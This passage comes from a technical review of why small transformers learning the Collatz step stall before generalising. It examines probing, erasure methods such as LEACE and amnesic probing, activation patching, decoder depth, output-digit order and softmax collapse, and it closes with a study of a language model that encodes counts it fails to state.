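With large bases, the problem is instead the number of digit pairs. Base 48 has 2,304 possible pairs of neighbouring digits, and an integer up to 10,000 contains at most two of them, so a training set of 1,000 integers can't include every pair. Each output digit still depends on only one pair, and the measure of how far a dependency reaches doesn't reflect how many cases there are to learn.

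### Was binary impossible to learn?

The score of zero in binary was the most striking result of the early sweep, and Gomezjurado took it to mean that binary gave the decoder too little local structure to use. Before that run collapsed, the model had memorised its training set and correctly answered 89.5% of the even inputs and 22.1% of the odd inputs in the held-out set. At one point, the encoder's vectors almost exactly reversed direction between consecutive checkpoints.

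The encoder's vectors came to vary along only about one dimension, which suggests that training had become unstable. This doesn't look like memorisation defeating generalisation, as in the theory of Varma and colleagues, because a memorising network still has to distinguish its training examples. The collapse to zero wasn't typical of binary models either. In June's transfer experiment, six binary models trained from scratch for 300,000 steps finished between 11.7% and 52.0%.

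October's binary models scored almost perfectly with 32,000 integers, which shows that the early sweep had compared the bases at a training-set size that was ample for base 6 but far too small for binary. Ootani describes a similar false limit in the small transformer, which failed in all ten runs on a sum of products modulo 10 when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs but learned the task almost perfectly with 40%. Repeated runs also overturned two other conclusions that Ootani had been inclined to draw from single runs.

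### Removing and adding long carries

If the models lack examples of long carries, changing the supply of those examples should affect their accuracy. The early versions include two experiments that test this. Both use a count of the steps in computing 3n + 1 that pass on a nonzero carry. For 173 written in base 8, the count is three.

In the first experiment, Gomezjurado removed every odd integer with more than two carries from training. Accuracy on even inputs stayed at 99.9%, but accuracy on odd inputs levelled off at 38.3%. By exact count, 40% of the odd integers up to 10,000 have at most two carries in base 8. The model's score is therefore about what it would get by answering nearly all of these correctly and nearly all the others wrongly. It had learned the cases it trained on but had not extended the rule to inputs with more carries.

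In the second experiment, training included extra odd integers with long carries. Accuracy on odd inputs stayed at 91.5%, while accuracy on even inputs fell to 26.9%. A shortage of examples could still explain the lack of improvement on odd inputs if the extra examples were mostly repetitions, since repeating an integer doesn't increase the number of distinct ones. The fall on even inputs is harder to explain this way, because halving in base 8 has only 16 cases, and even a hundred different even integers should be enough to show them all. Either the sampling left very few even integers or the model was losing a rule it had enough data to learn.

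Neither experiment shows which part of the network lacked the carry rule. Either an encoder or a decoder that computed the carries would fail on long ones if it had never needed to compute them before.

### Does the data account rule out a decoder bottleneck?

Even if a shortage of training examples causes the delay, the shortage might affect the decoder most. Changing the base doesn't show whether it does, because local carries make the arithmetic easier wherever in the network it happens.

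The thresholds show that the same kind of model learns without the long delay when it has enough integers, so there is no need to suppose that decoders have special difficulty turning features into digits. The experiments with frozen encoders give stronger evidence against a decoder bottleneck at 1,000 integers. That many examples were enough for a new decoder to learn on a trained encoder but not on a random one, which suggests that the scarce data mainly delayed the formation of useful features.

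Experiments on modular addition support the same conclusion. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training term that made hidden states more similar within chosen groups of inputs. Grouping inputs with the same value of a + b, the correct structure for the task, sped up generalisation. Grouping them by a − b did not, and random groups prevented generalisation. The delay in that model therefore depended on how long it took to form the right features. But the model had one layer and no separate encoder, so we can't apply the result directly to a six-layer Collatz decoder.

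A network can also generalise from fewer examples than it usually needs if it gets information about the rule from another source. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained a model on addition and subtraction modulo 107 with only 20% of the examples, and it didn't generalise within 30,000 iterations. When it also learned to match the output probabilities of a model that had already mastered the same operations modulo 113, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weights were growing. This result is difficult to reconcile with any explanation of grokking that requires the weights to shrink. It also means that the number of examples needed depends on the whole training procedure, so measuring it for an encoder and decoder trained together doesn't show how many the decoder would need by itself.

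## Does the decoder use the information that a probe finds?

Under the decoder hypothesis, the encoder holds information that the decoder fails to use. A probe can show only that the information is there. To find out whether the decoder uses it, researchers change a trained model's hidden states and see how its answers change. Erasure removes a feature from the hidden states, and patching replaces some hidden states with those from another input.

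### Removing a direction

Suppose a linear probe predicts parity from a hidden state h with weights w. Let v = w/‖w‖, the unit vector along w. Erasing this direction gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The new state has no component along v, so the probe gives the same score to every input. For a feature with C possible values there are C − 1 directions to remove, because a softmax depends only on the differences between the C scores. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, then

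h′ = h − VVᵀh.

This disables the old probe, but a new probe might still find the feature. Consider a hidden state of two numbers, (s + u, u), where s is +1 for even inputs and −1 for odd ones, and u is unrelated noise with mean zero. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves half of s in each number:

| Method | State after erasure | Can a new linear probe find parity? |
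|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's direction | (s/2 + u, s/2 + u) | Partly |
| Mean projection | (0, u) | No |
| LEACE | (u, u) | No |

Mean projection removes the direction that joins the average even state to the average odd state, which here is (1, 0). It also destroys the copy of u in the first number. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that avoids this by changing the states as little as possible:

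x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average state, W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example, this subtracts s and leaves u unchanged. The method relies on the theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state.

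The theorem covers only linear classifiers. If even inputs were split equally between −1 and +1 on a line and odd inputs were all at 0, both groups would average 0, but a small nonlinear network could easily tell them apart. A six-layer decoder might therefore recover a feature after a perfect linear erasure.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to study which grammatical information BERT relies on to predict the words in a sentence. They fitted a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, fitted another classifier to what remained, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than always choosing the most common label.

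A probe of BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94%. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut that accuracy to 62%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy.

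Erasure can also damage a model by removing unrelated information, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, erasure cut accuracy to 62% while random removal left it at 90%, so most of the fall came from removing those particular directions. The result for grammatical relations was much less clear. Erasing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions cut accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%.

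In a second control, they supplied the correct labels as extra input to BERT's output layer and retrained that layer. If the missing property caused the damage, accuracy should recover. It recovered fully for coarse parts of speech. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74%, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with more precise methods. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after removal of the property, followed by its accuracy after removal of the same number of random directions:

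| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7%, 4.7% | 14.6%, 4.9% | 73.0%, 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5%, 94.0% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 86.9%, 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8%, 93.7% | 71.0%, 94.0% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With repeated projection, the random removal did more damage than the targeted one in two of the three cases. The other two methods needed far fewer directions and passed the control every time. After either one, a new probe for grammatical relations was only 14% accurate, down from about 75% and close to the 11% that a constant guess would get. The apparent importance of grammatical relations fell from 85 points to 15 or 7, depending on the method. Without these controls, the size of a drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a feature.

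### Erasing parity from the Collatz encoder

In the April and June versions of the Collatz study, Gomezjurado erased the parity direction from the encoder's final hidden states at successive points in training. This reduced accuracy most at step 18,000, by 8.2 percentage points, just before that run's accuracy jumped. By step 22,000 the reduction had shrunk to 0.3 points. Gomezjurado concluded that the decoder first relies on a simple parity cue and later on information spread over more directions.

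This result counts against the simplest form of the decoder hypothesis. If the decoder had not yet learned to use parity at step 18,000, erasing it would not have hurt performance. The decoder was evidently using parity for at least some inputs during the plateau, so its remaining errors must have had some other cause as well.

However, the loss could be modest even if parity mattered a lot. A model that lost parity and treated every number as even would keep all its correct answers to even inputs, which are most of its correct answers on the plateau. Measuring the loss separately for even and odd inputs would show whether this happened.

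The June version extends the experiment to other features of the fully trained base-8 model:

| Erased feature | Directions removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| n mod 2 | 1 | 0.000 |
| n mod 4 | 3 | 0.000 |
| n mod 8 | 7 | 0.000 |
| n mod 16 | 15 | 0.001 |
| Last input digit | 7 | 0.000 |
| Magnitude (the rough size of n) | 7 | 0.141 |

Removing the same number of random directions never reduced performance by more than 0.005. Gomezjurado inferred that the remainders had become redundant and that the decoder now depended mainly on magnitude.

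The rows for n mod 8 and the last input digit describe the same quantity. The answer depends on that quantity despite the zero loss in those rows, since the inputs 255 and 256 differ only in their last digit but have different answers. Something in the encoder's vectors must therefore still distinguish the two inputs after the erasure.

The last digit may survive the erasure in other directions, because at the last position it may affect many directions that a probe fitted to averaged vectors does not need. Alternatively, the encoder may have already worked out much of the answer, and the decoder may read the answer's digits instead of the input's. Fitting new probes after the erasure would help to distinguish these explanations, but the probe accuracies that the June version lists with these results were measured before the erasure.

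The result for magnitude is more informative, because a positive loss shows that the decoder depended on something in the erased directions. But the number of input digits and the leading digit already give the rough size of n, so the encoder need not have learned to compute magnitude.

The random control is also fairly easy to pass. Removing r random directions from a d-dimensional state removes, on average, only r/d of its squared length, which is under 3% for seven directions out of 256. The magnitude directions might hold a much larger share of the variation between inputs, in which case removing them would change the state more, whatever they represented. A stricter control would remove seven directions with similar variation but no connection to magnitude.

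Gomezjurado repeated these erasures at 50 points in training. Erasing remainders reduced accuracy most during the plateau and less afterward, while the drop from erasing magnitude grew steadily and became the larger of the two near step 50,000. Part of that growth may reflect the model's improvement, since accuracy can fall further from 95% than from 38%.

### Erasing the last digit from Pythia

The most striking erasure result in the June version comes from the language model Pythia-1.4B. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on Collatz, its exact match was 0.845. When Gomezjurado removed the 15 directions that a probe for n mod 16 used at layer 4, exact match fell to 0.043. Removing 15 random directions lowered exact match by only 0.005.

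This shows that the model used the directions the probe had found, but not that it had learned an abstract feature such as "remainder modulo 16". Erasing only the last input digit, which takes seven directions, lowered accuracy by 0.800, almost as much as the 0.802 for erasing n mod 16. Hiding one digit of the input could therefore account for nearly all of the damage. Someone who knew every digit but the last would have eight candidates for n and would guess right about one time in eight. The model was right less often than that with the last digit erased.

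Erasing the directions for T(n) mod 8 caused a drop of 0.670. This quantity is a property of the answer, but it depends only on the last two input digits, so its directions probably overlap with the directions for those digits. To show that the model uses something it has computed, one would have to erase a quantity that combines several digits while leaving the digits themselves readable.

The effect weakened deeper in the network. The erasures lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 at layer 12 and at most 0.01 at layer 20. By then, the information had probably moved to other positions or directions. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, erasing n mod 16 at layer 4 still lowered accuracy by 0.373, and erasing the last digit lowered it by 0.412. But on four-digit addition, no erasure changed the finished model's accuracy by more than 0.005, although addition also depends on its input digits.

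These results are weak evidence about the gap that the June version set out to explain. Before fine-tuning, the probes were perfect but exact match was zero, so erasure could not have lowered it. By step 200 the model got most answers right. If erasure lowers exact match at that point, it shows what a mostly successful model depends on, which may differ from what the model lacked when it was failing.

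### Patching

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on a donor input, saves some of the hidden states, and inserts them into a run on a source input. In the Collatz model, the source could be 173, written 255, and the donor 174, written 256. If replacing only the encoder's vector for the last digit changed the answer from 1010 to 127, that vector would carry everything the decoder needs to tell the two inputs apart.

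*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Inserting hidden states from a run that gives the desired behaviour into one that doesn't shows which states are sufficient to restore that behaviour. Inserting states from the failing run into the successful one shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree. If the decoder can get the parity from either of two positions, corrupting one leaves the answer correct, and repairing one is enough to restore the answer when both are corrupt. If the decoder needs both positions, corrupting one breaks the answer, but repairing one of two corrupt positions doesn't fix it.

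The choice of replacement also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and states from other inputs as options. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Patching in a state from another real input reduces this risk, though mixing two runs can still produce an unusual combination. It also allows a more specific prediction, that the model should switch to the other input's answer, whereas with erasure one can predict only that the model will make more mistakes.

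### A represented quantity that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used patching to test whether a network uses the intermediate steps of a known formula. Their task, base-digit extraction, gives the model a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. The model must output

y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 173, B = 8 and D = 2, a person might compute 8² = 64, then 173/64 ≈ 2.7, round down to 2, and take the remainder modulo 8, which is still 2. This is the first digit of 255.

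They trained three decoder-only transformers with ten layers each, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on a test set of number and base pairs that had not occurred in training. These models have no separate encoder, but the positions that write the answer attend to the positions that hold N, B and D, much as a Collatz decoder attends to its encoder's vectors.

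Linear regressions on the hidden states made it look as if the models followed the formula. At the position of the D digit, the regressions recovered B^D after the first layer (R² = 1.00) and the exact and rounded values of N/B^D after the third layer (R² up to 0.96). They recovered the answer best late in the network, at a position where the model writes the answer (R² = 0.94). Regressions on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotients and 0.33 for the answer.

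A regression could already recover much of the information about the intermediate quantities from untrained networks with the same design. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect R² for B^D after the first layer, and at most 33% of the gap for the quotients at the D position. Training therefore made the intermediates easier to recover, but their presence was partly a result of the architecture and the inputs.

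Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the answer positions to the D position, in some layers at a time:

| Layers with the connection blocked | Exact match |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First two | 73.1% |
| First three | 55.9% |
| All ten | 32.1% |
| Last six | 99.8% |
| Last eight | 91.0% |
| Last nine | 35.1% |

The quotients are most accessible at the D position after the third layer, and the fourth layer is the first in which the answer positions can read that state. Yet the models kept 91.0% accuracy when only the first two layers could read from the D position. Most of what they needed from it came through the second layer, which reads the state left by the first. These results don't show what the models read there, because the quotients were already quite accessible in early states.

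Patching could show whether the decoder uses the information that a probe finds. Darade and Thorat changed only the keys and values that the answer positions read from the D position, replacing them with those from a donor prompt. When the donor prompt asked for a different digit of the same number in the same base, patching the second layer alone produced the donor's answer 68% of the time and kept the original answer 25% of the time. Across the three models, the donor's answer appeared between 43% and 81% of the time.

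They then patched the connection in every layer, using donors that differed from the source in one respect only:

| What differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number N | 100% | 0% |
| The base B | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position D | 0% | 99.8% |

Suppose the source prompt is for digit 2 of 173 (255 in base 8), and the donor prompt is for digit 2 of 237 (355 in base 8). The quotient N/B^D is about 2.7 for the source and 3.7 for the donor. If the answer positions read this quotient from the D position, the patch should change the answer from 2 to 3, but the answer never changed in tests of this kind. If the donor prompt is instead for digit 1 of 173, the patch should change the answer to 5, and in tests of this kind the answer nearly always switched as expected. The D position gave the answer positions the index of the requested digit but no usable information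 about N or B.

A search for a smaller set of attention connections that could still do the task kept about a fifth of the possible connections, counting each layer separately, and accuracy stayed at 93.4%. Information about N, B and D travelled to the answer positions by mostly separate routes and came together there. The search found 18 routes across the three models, and 17 of them appeared in all three.

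Darade and Thorat's patching shows only that the answer positions don't receive the quotient from the D position, where the regressions found it. The answer positions could still carry out the formula, or something close to it, once the three inputs arrive. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens inside those positions, so they don't claim that the models never compute the quotient.

### Why a network would hold a quantity it does not use

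A hidden state can contain a quantity that the decoder doesn't use, because attention passes on only part of the state. From another position with hidden state h, an answer position receives only the key W_K h and the value W_V h, where W_K and W_V are learned matrices. If both matrices map the quotient's direction to nearly zero, the quotient doesn't reach the answer position, even if a probe can easily read it from h.

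Darade and Thorat suggest why the quotient would be there. Each transformer layer applies the same weights at every position. If the answer positions need a transformation that combines N, B and D, the weights that perform it also act at the D position. That position can attend to N and B, so the weights may produce a similar quantity there as a by-product.

These models were almost never wrong, so an unused feature is not by itself evidence that the decoder is failing. The decoder may get what it needs in another way. The same could be true of features that probes find in a Collatz encoder during the plateau. To call one of these features blocked knowledge, one would have to show that the decoder's answers would improve if it used the feature.

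A similar patch could test which part of the Collatz model works out the carries. The base-8 inputs 255 and 251 have the same middle digit, but it receives a different carry from the right in each. One could run the model on 255 but replace the keys and values that the decoder reads from the middle position with those from 251. Since the middle digits match, any change in the answer would have to come from information that the encoder had brought there from elsewhere, such as the carry. If the answer stayed at 1010, the decoder might be working out the carry itself from the last digit or getting it from another position.

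## Can the decoder's size, its digit order or its output layer hold back a correct answer?

A decoder can receive all the information it needs and still give wrong answers. It might have too few layers to finish the computation, it might have to write the hardest digit first, or its output layer might turn a good final vector into the wrong token. Any of these could make the decoder the bottleneck, and each would produce different experimental results.

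### Does a deeper decoder do better?

In the April version of the Collatz study, Gomezjurado kept the encoder at six layers, varied the number of decoder layers, and trained each base-8 model for up to 500,000 steps:

| Decoder layers | Accuracy on odd inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% |
| 2 | below 90% |
| 4 | 93.6% |
| 6 | below 90% |

Accuracy on even inputs was at least 99.6% at every depth. The one-layer decoder also learned faster at first, reaching 80% accuracy on odd inputs at step 44,000, while the four-layer decoder took until step 102,000.

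If the decoder were too small, adding layers should raise accuracy until it was large enough and then make little difference. Extra layers don't reduce what a decoder can compute. Each layer adds an update to the vectors it receives, so a two-layer decoder can closely match a one-layer decoder by making its second update almost zero. The two-layer model's lower score must therefore be due to less successful training rather than a lack of capacity.

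Variation between runs could explain the whole pattern. In the June version's base sweep, the base-8 model scored 97.3% with the same six-layer decoder and the same 500,000 training steps. About half of the held-out integers are odd, so that model must have been right on at least 94% of them. No decoder in the depth sweep did that well, and the six-layer decoder there was one of the two worst.

The results for nine models of different sizes in the June version also give no sign that size limited the scores. After 200,000 steps, the smallest model, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and hidden states of 128 numbers, scored 96.8%. The largest, with three layers in each part and hidden states of 512 numbers, scored 96.7%. The other seven scored between 85.3% and 95.9%.

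April's sweep also included a control for the number of weights. Gomezjurado trained a one-layer decoder with feed-forward networks of 1,900 units instead of 1,024, to match the 8.96 million weights of the model with four decoder layers. It scored 92.6% on odd inputs, only 0.2 points more than the one-layer decoder with 1,024 units. Gomezjurado concluded that the number of weights did not explain the advantage of four layers.

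That advantage is only 1.2 points, too small to need an explanation when runs vary this much. The control also appears to have changed the encoder. Widening only the decoder's feed-forward network to 1,900 units gives about 6.2 million weights. The total reaches about 8.96 million only if the six encoder layers are widened too. Matching that total by widening the decoder alone would take about 7,200 units.

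A capacity limit would be more convincing if small decoders had trouble fitting even their training examples, and if accuracy rose with decoder depth on every seed when all the decoders used the same frozen encoder. Freezing the encoder matters because otherwise it can compensate for a shallow decoder by learning to do more of the arithmetic. The October models, which had six decoder layers, fitted their training sets in bases 6 and 8 within 1,500 steps, and when trained on enough integers they were almost perfect on held-out inputs.

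### The decoder-only models that got nothing right

June's decoder-only models got no answers right in any of five bases, which had seemed to show that the decoder was failing completely. Gomezjurado concluded from this that researchers should focus on the readout rather than the encoder.

The lesson lost its main support when October's models of the same size scored above 99% with enough integers, although they needed somewhat more integers than the encoder-decoder models. The June version already contained a counterexample, Pythia-1.4B, which is also a decoder-only model and learned the task quickly.

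Testing the June models on the integers they were trained on would help to find what was wrong with their set-up. If a model predicted each digit correctly when given the correct earlier digits, but got no complete answers right without that help, the fault would probably be in the generation procedure or the scoring. If it could not predict the digits even when given the correct earlier ones, training had failed.

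Probe accuracy also fell in the final layers of the June models, which Gomezjurado took as a sign that the information was lost on its way to the output. But the last vector only has to identify the next token, so a successful model might also discard the remainders of n there. Running the same probes on one of the successful October models would show whether the fall is related to failure.

### Writing the leading digit first

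The Collatz models write the leading digit of the answer first, but carries start at the other end. Ordinary addition shows the difficulty:

| Sum | Leading digit first | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 247 + 352 | 5, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 5 |
| 248 + 352 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6 |

247 + 352 is 599, but 248 + 352 is 600, so changing the units digit from 7 to 8 changes the leading digit from 5 to 6. A model that writes the leading digit first therefore has to take account of every column before it starts. If it writes the units digit first, it can work through 248 + 352 one column at a time. It adds 8 + 2 = 10 and writes 0, then adds 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and writes 0, then adds 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and writes 6.

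In this order, the model doesn't have to store the carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer in different orders, explains why. When the two digits in a column add up to nine, the answer digit in that column shows whether there was a carry. A 0 means that a carry came in and went on to the next column, and a 9 means that there was none. In the second sum above, the tens digits add up to nine and the model has just written 0, so the hundreds column receives a carry.

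The same method works for 3n + 1. In base 8, 173 is 255 and its successor, written in reverse, is 0, 1, 0, 1. At the middle digit, 3·5 = 15 would give a 7 without an incoming carry. The model has written a 1, which is two steps past 7 in base 8 (7, 0, 1), so the incoming carry was 2. The total was 17, so the next carry is also 2. Each new digit depends only on the input digit in its own place, the input digit to the right and the answer digit just written.

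Digit order is a decoder problem only if the decoder works out the carries. The encoder processes all the input digits at once and can work out the carries before the decoder starts. It could do this without one layer per digit by combining the effects of neighbouring digits in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for a five-digit number and four for a 14-digit binary one.

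The June version has some evidence about what the decoder reads before it writes the first digit. Each layer's cross-attention has eight heads, each with its own attention weights. Gomezjurado measured how a layer's attention to the last input digit was divided between its heads. In three of four base-8 runs, a single head accounted for most of that attention at some point on the plateau (89%, 95% and 97%). In the first of these runs, that head's share fell to 21% within 4,000 steps, while the loss dropped steeply. These shares compare the heads with one another, so they don't show how much attention the digit received in total or whether the answer depended on it. They fit the erasure result that the decoder was using parity on the plateau.

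### Does reversing the answer help?

The best-known evidence that digit order matters comes from Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), who found in *Teaching arithmetic to small transformers* that reversing the output digits reduced the number of examples a model needed to learn addition. But in *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 10.6 million weights to add four numbers between 0 and 999, and the models that wrote the leading digit first learned faster than those that wrote the units digit first. In both formats, the models learned the high digits of the answer before the low ones.

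Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that models first learn simple correlations in the data. The leading digit of a sum is correlated with the leading digit of each number being added, so a model can make a useful guess from one of them. But knowing three of the four units digits doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum better than chance. The model has to combine all four, which have 10,000 possible combinations.

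A further experiment supports this account. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write the units digit first, without penalizing its errors on the thousands digit. The model failed to learn the other three digits, which stayed at about 90% error, the rate expected from guessing. Since the model writes the thousands digit last, it could not have been using that digit to write the others. Training on the easier thousands digit apparently helps the model build features that the harder digits also need.

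Reversal may help more with the Collatz step than with adding four numbers, because the last digit of 3n + 1 depends only on the last digit of n. In base 8, an odd n has only four possible last digits. But digit order can't explain the whole effect of the base. Division by 3 also needed much more data in bases not divisible by 3, even though its remainders are carried in the same order as the digits are written.

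If reversing the answers removed the plateau with the same 1,000 training integers, that would show that digit order contributed to the delay. It would not show whether the encoder or the decoder had been slow, since the easier task might also lead the encoder to learn different features. One could therefore also freeze a trained encoder and train new decoders on it in both digit orders. If the encoder had already computed the carries, the decoders should learn about equally fast. If the decoders had to compute the carries themselves, they would probably learn faster with the units digit first.

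### Can the output head express the answer?

The output head is a linear map, which limits the combinations of scores it can produce. Let h be the decoder's final vector, with d numbers, and let W be a matrix with one row for each of the K tokens in the vocabulary. The scores are

s = Wh.

If the final vectors from many positions form the rows of a matrix H, their scores form the matrix S = HWᵀ, whose rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts one constant from each row of S, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the logarithms of the correct probabilities form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, no choice of H and W can reproduce them exactly. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, credit this result, known as the softmax bottleneck, to Yang and colleagues (2018).

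The limit matters only if the vocabulary is larger than the hidden state. A base-8 Collatz model has 11 tokens, so the matrix has 11 columns and its rank can't exceed 11, far below the 256 dimensions of the hidden state. If the 11 rows of W are linearly independent, the vector

h = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹s

produces any scores s that one might want. Even the base-48 model has only 51 tokens.

A low-rank output head can still choose the right digit. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give any one token a probability as close to 1 as desired, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens' rows in the output matrix are spaced evenly around a circle and the hidden state h points at the correct one, that token gets the highest score, and lengthening h widens its lead. The output head doesn't need to do more than this in arithmetic, because there is only one correct next token.

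The head can still have badly learned weights. In some counting models, for example, its rows for the digits don't line up with the direction that encodes the count. Retraining the head alone would correct this fault, but no amount of training would remove a rank limit.

### Does the output head weaken the training signal?

A head that can express the right answer may still slow down learning. During training, the loss gives each of the K scores a gradient, which indicates how that score should change. These gradients reach the layers below only through W, which maps the K numbers to d. If K is larger than d, some directions of the gradient have no effect on those layers.

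In several families of language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Pythia, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the gradient in these lost directions has 95% to 99% of the gradient's length. The surviving part still has 14% to 31% of the original length, rather than the 1% to 5% that subtraction would suggest, because the two parts are perpendicular and so their squared lengths add up. For example, if the lost part has 95% of the original length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%.

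An experiment to test whether the loss matters compared eight language models of about 2 billion weights that differed only in the rank of the output head. The model with the highest rank (4,096) reached the final loss of the model with the lowest (32) after a sixteenth as much training text.

They also trained smaller models on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this rule for any vocabulary, but the models found it harder to learn as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols and hidden states of 576 numbers, no learning rate they tried worked properly. This could be partly because each symbol appears less often in a larger vocabulary.

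Later experiments make the gradient explanation more convincing. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a second output path that can copy a token from earlier in the text. These models learned to repeat symbols at every vocabulary size tested, up to about 512,000, where ordinary models were only 34% accurate. A copying path would make this task easier whether or not the gradient explanation is right. But in ordinary language modelling, most of the path's benefit disappeared when Godey and Artzi stopped gradients from flowing back through it. The benefit also disappeared in models that read text one byte at a time, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the hidden state.

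Like those byte-level models, the small Collatz models lose no direction of the gradient, because their output layer has 11 independent rows in 256 dimensions. Pythia-1.4B has a large vocabulary, but it learned the Collatz step in a few hundred training steps, so gradient loss evidently didn't hold it back for long.

### When rounding stops the learning

A small vocabulary doesn't protect against rounding errors in the softmax. For one output digit, define the margin m as the correct token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The loss is then

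log(1 + e^(−m)).

In exact arithmetic, training can always lower the loss on a correct answer a little by widening the margin m. In the usual 32-bit format, however, adding anything smaller than 2^(−24) to 1 gives exactly 1. This happens when m exceeds 24·log 2, or about 16.6. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct token are then both zero.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and show that it can prevent grokking. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, using 40% of the possible pairs. The networks fitted their training examples, but accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at chance. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the same networks generalised. With larger training sets, networks with the ordinary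 softmax began to generalise, then stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse happened later with 64-bit precision. Deliberately setting the gradient for the correct token to zero stopped generalisation similarly.

Prieto and colleagues also identified a cause of delayed generalisation that comes before the collapse. Once a network gets every training example right, most of each update makes all the scores larger, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. When they removed that part of the update, networks generalised quickly.

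Weight decay doesn't always prevent the collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the calculation so that the small term is never lost. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks using the corrected calculation generalised faster on all five seeds and averaged 100% accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard one. On another task, trained without weight decay, the standard calculation led to a sudden rise in the loss, and test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With the correction, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

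The Collatz models may be at risk of this. According to Barron and colleagues, weight decay stops the margin growing at about log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the optimiser. April's runs used 32-bit numbers and ε = 10⁻⁹, so growth would stop at about 20.7, above the limit of 16.6. But the margins may not have got that far, because the learning rate in those runs fell to zero by the end of training and the weight decay was only a hundredth as strong as in the tests of the formula.

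April's runs had sudden failures that look somewhat similar. The model with four decoder layers dropped from 88.4% to 74.3% near step 100,000 and was back at 90.4% two checkpoints later. In the binary run, the loss rose sharply just before accuracy collapsed permanently. Other kinds of instability can look the same, so identifying the cause would require counting the training digits whose computed loss was exactly zero, then repeating the runs with the corrected calculation.

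A complete collapse can't explain the plateau, because October's snapshots show that the encoder was still improving during it. Rounding could have slowed that improvement, but this would not support the decoder hypothesis. When the gradient vanishes at the output, the encoder also loses its training signal, and a better decoder would not restore it.

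## Where have models been found to hold a number they fail to state?

The probes on Collatz encoders mostly recovered quantities such as parity, from which a model must still calculate the answer. In research on counting and addition, probes have recovered the answer itself from models that wrote a different one. These cases look more like readout failures, because the model seems to have little left to do except write the number down. Most of these models are decoder-only, so the readout here means the output head, sometimes together with the layers just below it.

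### Counting cats in a paragraph

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a public language model. Each prompt contained a paragraph and a counting question, such as how many cats the paragraph mentions. A linear regression on the model's hidden states, which are vectors of 4,096 numbers, predicted the count with an R² of 0.997.

In the main tests, the counts ran from 1 to 9, and the model always scored some other token, such as a space or a line break, above the right digit as the next token. Garcia therefore also compared the scores of only the nine digit tokens. Among these, the right digit scored highest 13.7% of the time, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing.

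Garcia then tried two repairs. The first retrained only the nine rows of the output head that compute the digits' scores, which is 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights. The second applied LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, to the query and value maps of the attention layers. This added 7.67 million weights.

| Model | Right digit beats other digits | Right digit beats all tokens | Free generation |
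|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

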